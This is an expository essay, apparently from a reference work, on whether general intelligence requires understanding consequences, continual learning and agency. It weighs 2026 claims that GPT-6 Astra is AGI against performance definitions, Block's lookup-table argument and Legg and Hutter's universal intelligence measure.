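# Whether general intelligence requires understanding consequences, continual learning and agency

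## The question and the terms it uses

General intelligence is competence that is broad and adaptable instead of tied to one kind of task. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an artificial system with general intelligence, usually at about the human level. Many researchers hold that such a system only has to perform well on a wide enough range of cognitive tasks. Others hold that it must also understand what its actions bring about, keep learning from what happens, and pursue goals in the world. This disagreement is older than today's AI systems, but a product launch in September 2026 gave the two sides a concrete case to argue over.

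### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) but leaves users to decide whether Astra fits the definition.

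The claim was less definite than the slogan, since at the same briefing Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a news report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The contract was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and leaked documents discussed in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) had put the threshold for declaring AGI at $100 billion in profits. Before the announcement, Brockman had said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one, but he did not settle on which.

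Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang had declared AGI twice before, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). In March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a test that his September post did not mention. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) similarly objected that neither executive's statement came with a particular definition, test or threshold of evidence.

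The sceptics' objections differed, though. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra had matched every human cognitive ability. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Walsh predicted that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. More tests could in principle settle that factual dispute. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same magazine that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra against. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AGI had plainly not arrived, and described asking GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move some old playlists to Spotify. The model did it, but Halperin had to supervise for three hours. The anecdote shows that Halperin felt the ability to work alone was missing,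 though it is not evidence about Astra.

Other researchers disagree about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. He considers those models general, though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser compares this view with that of Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term. Bach holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire Internet and would learn much better than people do from much less. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on all of Astra's test results and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

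### Three conditions beyond performance

A performance definition counts a system as generally intelligent if it does well enough on a wide enough range of cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind's definition, which Fletcher and Khan quote as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", is purely a performance definition. The one in OpenAI's charter comes close, since it describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But the charter also calls those systems "highly autonomous", as Franzen (2026) notes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, and autonomy concerns how a system works, not only how good the results are.

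Definitions from the research literature tend to require more. Fletcher and Khan find that they repeatedly emphasize adaptation, learning, transfer and open environments. Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, goes further and estimates that large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Under the proposal at issue, which combines these demands, a system is generally intelligent only if it understands the consequences of its actions, learns continually and has agency. Learning continually means improving lastingly from experience during use, without a separate training phase. Agency means pursuing goals by acting on the world.

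Suppose a small firm has a tax handbook and a new bookkeeper. The handbook may well outscore the bookkeeper on a written test of tax rules if somebody looks up each answer in the index, but the test leaves out most of what the owner pays the bookkeeper for. If the owner is deciding whether to send a large invoice in December or January, the bookkeeper can work out how each choice would affect the tax bill, the firm's cash and the customer's patience, even though no chapter of the handbook covers that combination. This is understanding consequences. By March the bookkeeper has learned that one supplier tends to bill twice for the same delivery and has started checking. This is continual learning, and the handbook's text hasn't changed since January. When a payment is late, the bookkeeper chases it without being asked, which takes agency that the handbook lacks.

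The contrast is too easy in one respect, because a handbook would also fail any broad test. It covers one subject and cannot compose an answer to a question its authors never considered. A model that can answer questions about nearly anything is a harder case. A defender of performance definitions can also reply that the written test was too short. If both candidates were given three months of real bookkeeping, one that could not foresee consequences, learn or take the initiative would do badly. On this view, the three conditions add nothing to a broad enough test.

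### Models, training and use

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation that turns an input, mostly text, into more text. The calculation contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which nobody sets by hand. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program gives the network passages of existing text and has it predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the weights so that the words that came next become slightly more probable. Predicting well requires grammar and, as Musser points out, considerable knowledge of the world, which is why a system trained on one narrow-looking task can end up answering questions about chemistry and contract law.

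Most models then go through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trying actions and changing behaviour to get more reward. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a piece of software. A checking program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The model therefore learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from text that people wrote. According to Franzen, OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to the two stages together, with the second meant to teach the model to connect information and carry out increasingly long tasks.

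Training then stops, and the company copies the finished weights onto its servers, where every conversation uses the same weights. ChatGPT does not update its core weights directly from what a user types (Scienceline, 2026), but it can adapt within a conversation. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, for example, the model can then play it. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means adapting to information in the current input while the weights stay fixed. Once the explanation drops out of the input, the model can no longer play the game unless other software has saved a copy of the explanation.

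An agent, in the minimal sense, is a system that observes an environment and acts on it in a loop. A language model only turns inputs into outputs, so engineers make an agent by putting the model inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. For example, to fill in a web form, the harness sends the model a screenshot. The model outputs an action, such as a click at a certain point. The harness carries it out and sends back a new screenshot, and the loop continues until the form is complete.

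A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Both OpenAI and its critics cited ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's collection of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Scores on it can depend heavily on the harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that the same model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. "Astra can do this" may therefore describe the weights alone or the weights and the surrounding software together.

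The ambiguity matters a good deal for continual learning. If a model writes notes to a file and reads them a week later, its weights have not changed, but the model and the file together have arguably learned something. Stratechery's interviewer raised the point with Brockman, suggesting that AGI has "some connection to learning" and that a language model's learning is all in the past. Brockman replied that whether memory sits in the weights or on a scratchpad was a matter of "details". He still requires learning, but judges it by whether the system operates as one would expect of something that can learn from its user and adapt.

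### What "requires" can mean

"General intelligence requires continual learning" is an ambiguous sentence, and much of the debate slides between its meanings.

On the constitutive reading, learning is part of the definition of general intelligence, just as having three sides is part of the definition of a triangle. ARC Prize makes a constitutive claim when it defines AGI as the ability to learn every skill open to humans "as efficiently as a human can". A machine built with every human skill but slow to learn new ones would not meet that definition, however well it performed.

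On the evidential reading, a required ability is a sign of general intelligence. A driving examiner similarly asks candidates to park between two cars because the manoeuvre is a useful sample of their wider driving ability. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, drew up ten such tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. According to the AGI Society, they proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, though many generally intelligent people could not write the screenplay. ARC Prize also treats its own benchmark as evidence, and warned in advance that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

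A causal claim is about what it takes to produce something. Making bread requires an oven, for example, but a loaf is still bread after it comes out. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, in Brockman's retelling, separates what counts as intelligence from how to produce it. Turing proposed to call a machine intelligent if a person conversing with it could not tell it from a human being, which is a test of performance. He then argued that nobody could write down all the rules for passing, and that the way to succeed was to build a "child machine" and teach it with rewards and punishments. Learning was his method for passing the test, but it was not part of the test. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, also gave a causal answer when Scienceline asked what AI systems will need to achieve AGI, saying that some people are betting on continual learning. Anthropic's chief executive,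 Dario Amodei, has suggested that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, but whether he is right does not affect what general intelligence is.

The question is whether a system that lacks one of the three conditions thereby lacks general intelligence. A yes is a constitutive claim, but many of the arguments people offer for it support only an evidential or a causal claim. For example, human beings, the generally intelligent creatures we know best, learn throughout their lives. That makes continual learning a reasonable sign of general intelligence, but not necessarily part of its definition. Human beings also have a pulse, which few people would include in the definition. Another argument is that no laboratory will reach human breadth without machines that learn from their own experience. If it is sound, laboratories should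 build such machines, but a finished machine might still be generally intelligent after someone switched off its learning and left its existing skills intact, which the constitutive claim rules out.

The proposal holds that the three conditions are necessary for general intelligence, meaning that nothing can be generally intelligent without them. It does not hold that they are sufficient, meaning that anything that meets them is generally intelligent. A mouse, for example, foresees some of the results of its actions, learns throughout its life and pursues food, but nobody considers it a general intelligence at the human level. Performance definitions, by contrast, treat success on tasks as sufficient, so a system that performs well enough on enough tasks qualifies as generally intelligent.

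The two positions are logically compatible. Under a performance definition, any system that performs well enough on enough tasks is generally intelligent. Under the proposal, any generally intelligent system understands consequences, learns continually and has goals. Anyone who accepts both must also accept that no system could perform that well without meeting all three conditions, and some people may believe this. The positions conflict only over a system that performs that well but lacks one of the conditions. The obvious candidate is a language model with fixed weights that does well on very wide-ranging tests.

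## Judging general intelligence by performance

The case for calling a language model with fixed weights generally intelligent goes back to Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game.

### Turing's imitation game

In the first version of the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions. An interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Because the players are hidden and their answers are typed, the interrogator can't judge by appearance or voice. The questions can be about nearly anything, and Turing's examples include writing a sonnet, adding two numbers and solving a chess problem.

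Turing defended the game by comparing it with how people judge one another. Professor Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks, and that we get by on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners also use conversation to find out whether a student has understood something or learnt it by rote. In an oral examination Turing imagined, a witness explains that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness answers that the phrase means a typical one. Turing thought that if a machine could keep up answers of that quality, Jefferson would probably not dismiss it as a simple trick.

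Turing meant passing the imitation game to be sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. He granted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking, but so differently from people that it would lose. He also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including learning from experience and having initiative. He thought people were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, each built for a very limited purpose. This is a good answer to the prediction that machines will never have initiative, but it doesn't address the claim that intelligence requires initiative.

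Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. It took longer, but in a study from March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual people as human, according to an article by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego.

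### The argument that AI already qualifies

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics who had worked together at the same university, then argued that general intelligence in machines had arrived. *Nature* published their comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in February. Their argument has five steps.

The argument assumes that human beings have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues mention but set aside the view that nothing has it, not even people. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran called this assumption the important step. He doubted that Turing would have taken it, since Turing had a clear idea of universal computation but hardly used the word "intelligence" in his paper. The doubt is reasonable, but it does not favour either side, because people who require understanding,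 learning and agency also take human beings as their model.

The second step is to define general intelligence as a combination of breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They think it is enough to work with clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it however fast it multiplies.

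In the third step, Chen and colleagues remove four features from the list of requirements. A general intelligence need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields. It need not master every domain, because no individual does. It also need not be superintelligent or work the way a human mind works. The first three exclusions rest on the principle that it is unfair to demand of a machine what we don't demand of a person. That principle doesn't support the fourth, because every person has a human mind, so Chen and colleagues argue that the brain is only one possible design and that many human traits are accidents of evolution.

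Ordinary people meet all three conditions, so the principle of fairness gives no reason to drop them. A new bookkeeper, for example, can learn from last week's mistakes, and the principle doesn't rule out asking the same of a machine. Chen and colleagues therefore need a separate argument against each condition, and they reply briefly to objections about world models, learning, agency and bodies.

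In the fourth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what is needed to pass the Turing test. The second is expert performance: gold medals at academic olympiads, solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman performance, including revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that leading models had reached the first two levels by early 2026 and that very few people ever reach the third.

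The last step is an inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. We attribute general intelligence to other people without looking inside their heads, because it explains how they talk and solve problems better than luck or memorised answers would. Chen and colleagues argue that we should draw the same conclusion about a machine if we find the same evidence. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

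### Levels and scores

Researchers who want to track progress towards general intelligence need more than a yes-or-no test. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), rates systems on performance and generality. Performance rises from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", with human percentiles marking the levels. Generality is rated separately, so a chess program can be superhuman and narrow while a chatbot is emerging and general. Autonomy is a third axis, so a system can rank high on performance and generality while a person still directs everything it does. In effect, this denies that agency is a condition of general intelligence.

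Morris and colleagues also hold that a definition should concern capabilities, not processes. As *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out, they set processes aside because researchers have little insight into how many AI systems work, and they allow that processes may matter to later definitions if that changes. The principle is good advice about what to measure, but this practical reason for it doesn't show that processes are irrelevant to what intelligence is.

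According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Morris and colleagues describe what future benchmarks for the grid should look like but supply none that anyone could run. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues supplied a test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...", and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from human test results. One version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derive ten for machines from the rest. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% signifies AGI. *A Definition of AGI* gives the following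 scores for two OpenAI models.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
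| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most pointed objection concerns the zeros for storing memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions loses only ten points, and asks whether anyone could call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes the plain average, which lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Under the geometric mean, a standard alternative that multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero because one of its scores is zero.

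Reynolds's objection counts against using the percentage to measure progress. It is weaker against the definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues call a system AGI only if it scores 100%. A system that cannot store new memories can score at most 90%, so it is not AGI by their definition. The definition therefore comes close to requiring continual learning, and they arrive at this simply by listing what educated adults can do. It does not require agency, because none of the ten abilities is the ability to set or pursue goals, so a system could score 100% without ever starting anything on its own.

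The scores have aged quickly. *A minimal dynamical model* dates from November 2026, two months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, but still takes its figures for a frontier model from Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 table. The scale also has a ceiling. It compares models with a well-educated adult, and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so no later improvement can show up there. More generally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it, and that doubts about the reliability of benchmarks are growing. In the September dispute over Astra, Gary Marcus, who according to Forrester helped develop the ten-ability definition, relied instead on the harder list of tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage.

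### Block's lookup table

All these measures are based on results. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that gets every result right in a way that nobody would call intelligent.

In Block's thought experiment, a Turing test lasts one hour. People can type only so many sentences in that time, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible typed conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They then record the collection on tape.

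The interrogator starts the test by typing a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that open with exactly that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth line, and so on until the hour is up. It always has a sensible answer, because the programmers have provided for everything that anyone could type. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any input, the machine is intelligent. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

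Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. He rules out only one kind of process, in which every answer just repeats the result of somebody else's thinking. He does not require an intelligent being to think as people do, and would call Martians intelligent if they talked and traded with us but had quite different mental machinery.

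Nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that this impossibility doesn't matter, because the performance view is supposed to say what intelligence is, and a definition fails if it misclassifies any case we can coherently describe. A definition of "triangle" that included a four-sided figure would be wrong even if the figure were too big for anyone to draw.

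A defender of the performance definition could redefine intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without a store or a search that grows explosively with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this concedes his point, since the new clause is about internal processing. He is right as a matter of definition, and his example rules out a definition based purely on performance. But the revised definition adds only one restriction on how a system may produce its answers, and that restriction doesn't require goals or learning.

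The impossibility of a complete lookup table matters much more if performance is merely evidence of intelligence. A model with a trillion (10¹²) weights cannot store an entry for each of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so it must work out its replies by some method that applies to a great many of them. When such a model does well on a long and unpredictable test, we can rule out a complete lookup table as the explanation. Short or familiar tests are weaker evidence, because a system may have stored many of the answers. Block suspected that a machine with a modest stock of recorded replies and some conversational tricks might do about as well in a Turing test as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation.

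The philosopher Tim Maudlin brought the table back into the discussion in comments on Daily Nous in February 2026. He argued that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how big it would have to be is an open question, and that language models prove it need not be bigger than the universe. But language models would prove this only if we already knew that they were unintelligent, and we cannot learn that from the table, because they do not work like it.

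Block's example does not favour the three conditions over other tests either. Suppose the interrogator explains an invented card game in the first ten minutes and proposes a hand in the last ten. The machine will play it correctly, because the programmers included conversations in which Aunt Bertha picks up the rules. Block extends the idea to a robot whose tape covers every sequence of sights and sounds it could meet, and which acts in each situation just as a person would. That robot would chase late payments and stop trusting a supplier who had billed twice. Judged by its behaviour, it has both learning and agency. Anyone who says it doesn't really learn or pursue anything is judging by its inner processes, and must then explain which of those count. Block could not explain this, and wrote only of a "richness" of information processing that might have to do with applying abstract principles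 of problem solving and learning.

### The replies in *Nature*

*Nature* published two letters criticising Chen and colleagues over this gap between behaviour and process. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of the first letter and raises several very different objections.

One objection to judging by performance is that tests mislead. Developers train models on material that closely resembles the benchmarks, and the models then do worse in real settings that differ only a little. In medicine, for example, models have kept answering correctly after researchers removed information the answers should have depended on, which suggests that the models were using some other cue. These are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but the remedy is better tests, which defenders of the performance view also want.

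Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them, yet few of us would credit pigeons with flexible reasoning. In a more recent comparison, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final verdicts often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a firm answer. This is a real weakness, but the researchers found it by looking at how the models handled uncertain cases, so it is a difference in performance that a fuller test would count against them. The models' use of different criteria from people proves little by itself, as Block's Martians show.

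Quattrociocchi and colleagues' third complaint does bear on the three conditions. They say that "AGI" originally meant robust competence in new situations and autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, and that Chen and colleagues changed its meaning. They add that current models lack persistent goals and rely on people to set their tasks and check their work. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to the term "AGI". If this history is right, the people who introduced the term meant it to include goals, and Chen and colleagues may have been wrong to use it. But that wouldn't show that those people were right to include goals in the idea of general intelligence, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues give no further argument that they were.

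The second letter challenges the inference to the best explanation. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, although only people are. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation. We do have an alternative for language models, because engineers built them and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci would accept that a system is AGI only on evidence that its behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

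The letter identifies a real difference between the two cases, but its standard is too strict. Engineers know the procedure that set the weights but much less about what the finished weights compute, which is why Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Behavior can also be explained by both a mechanism and intelligence. If neuroscientists some day explained every word a person speaks by the firing of neurons, the person would still be intelligent, yet by Vannacci's standard there would no longer be evidence of it. The standard also doesn't support requiring an understanding of consequences, continual learning or agency, because a robot that learned every day and pursued its own goals would still run on a mechanism its engineers knew, and so would fail it too.

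### Whether AI only recombines known mathematics

Block's machine repeats what its programmers wrote, and the closest objection to language models is that they only rearrange what people have already written. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because the training text cannot contain a proof that nobody had found.

By early 2026, AI systems had solved several of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that these results came mainly from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Their objection was fair at the time. A comment under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quotes a paper on AI-assisted solutions, which concedes that the right expert could easily have answered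 any of its questions. The solution to one was an offhand remark in a 1981 article. Another commenter saw no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect them to.

AI systems went further in the autumn. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem asks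 whether every transformation of a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must carry some smaller part of the space into itself, as rotating a ball leaves its axis in place. An internal Anthropic model found a transformation that does not, and proof-checking software confirmed the argument.

These results are not limited to obscure problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. It also finds no sign that AI is mainly good at counterexamples like the one for invariant subspaces. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

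The charge that the model recombined known techniques is harder to test. In the Navier–Stokes case, the origin of the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the September proof is weaker evidence of originality, but its validity is unaffected. The invariant subspace result is a cleaner example, though a critic can still say that the model combined known techniques in a new way.

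The complaint that AI "only recombines" existing ideas also applies to most mathematicians. Turing answered a similar complaint, Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. He asked who could be certain that their own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of well-known general principles. He added that people see no merit in working out the consequences of a fact because they wrongly assume that all of them come to mind along with it. In February, "it only recombines" could describe a limit that kept AI below good mathematicians. If recombination is enough to settle problems that had defeated those mathematicians for decades, the phrase no longer identifies something AI systems can't do, though it may still describe how they work.

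On the performance view, this is strong evidence of depth, and arguably of Chen and colleagues' third level, which they did not think general intelligence required. It is not evidence of breadth, since a system could be good at proving theorems and bad at bookkeeping. The Navier–Stokes proof also doesn't show high performance without agency, at least in the minimal sense, because it was produced by thousands of agents working for more than three days rather than by a model answering a single question.

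## Defining intelligence by what an agent achieves

An older tradition defines intelligence in terms of goals rather than performance on tasks that somebody else sets. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

The word "computational" excludes success that comes from other causes, such as being tall enough to get a book down from a high shelf. Thinking of fetching a chair to reach the book does take intelligence. McCarthy believed that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees. The definition requires an ability to achieve goals but doesn't mention learning, so a program that already knew everything it needed could be intelligent. McCarthy listed learning from experience as one branch of AI research,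 alongside planning, search and others.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave the idea a mathematical form. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) begins with ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists. In each, an individual deals with an environment, has some kind of goal, and faces situations it could not fully know in advance. Legg and Hutter concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

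In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing, and the agent replies with an action. The reward conveys the goal without language, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

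An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
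- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits, which is the length of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
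- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits what we have seen. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also fits and makes the next number 58. Because simple environments get more weight, an agent does better on average if it prefers simple explanations.

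Suppose there are only two environments, A with a complexity of 2 bits and B with 3 bits. Their weights are 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻³ = 0.125. A specialist has mastered A and is useless in B. A learner starts out knowing neither and loses a fifth of the reward in each while it finds out what works. The third agent is a table in which somebody has written down the best action for every situation in both environments. (The first observation reveals which environment it is in.)

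| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.25 |
| Learner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.30 |
| Prewritten table | 1 | 1 | 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.375 |

The learner scores higher than the specialist because it is broader. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that just keeps statistics on which actions have worked. But the table scores higher than the learner, although it has discovered nothing for itself. The table is a small version of Block's machine, and Legg and Hutter accept the result. They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and do not care whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Although their measure is about agents and goals, it scores results, and in this respect it is a performance definition.

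The definition also treats learning in an unusual way, as just the dependence of present actions on past observations. The rule π stays fixed while the history that goes into it changes. In the coin game, for example, an agent could follow the rule "guess one for the first twenty rounds, and after that guess whichever number has come up most often". Anyone watching would say that this agent learns about the coins, even though its rule stays the same.

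A language model with fixed weights can learn in this sense, because its answers depend on the conversation so far. The main difference is that the history in the formula grows without limit, while a model can take in only so much text at once. If the model loses information it needs later, it gets less reward and a lower score, unless its harness has saved that information. The score doesn't depend on whether the lasting record is in the weights or in a file.

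Scoring well on the full measure is much harder for a table than scoring well in the toy case. Many environments begin the same way but later reward opposite actions, so no agent can know from the start which one it is in. To get a high score, any agent, including a table, must base its actions on what it has observed. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore requires something like learning, but it doesn't require the agent itself to change.

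The measure has serious technical problems. No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends almost entirely on environments of up to 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that. In the toy case, if B has a complexity of 5 bits instead of 3, its weight falls to about 0.03. The specialist still scores 0.25, but the learner's score drops to 0.225, so the narrower agent scores higher.

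The choice of reference computer matters too, because it determines which programs are short. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference computers would make little difference to highly intelligent machines, but they admitted that they had no elegant solution. But Jan Leike and Hutter later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any way of behaving, some choice of weights makes it the only optimal one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test built from randomly sampled programs. The test gave sensible results on the first reference computer tried, which is encouraging but only one case. The formula defines precisely what it would mean to judge intelligence by results, but we can't use it to determine whether GPT-6 Astra is more intelligent than a bookkeeper.

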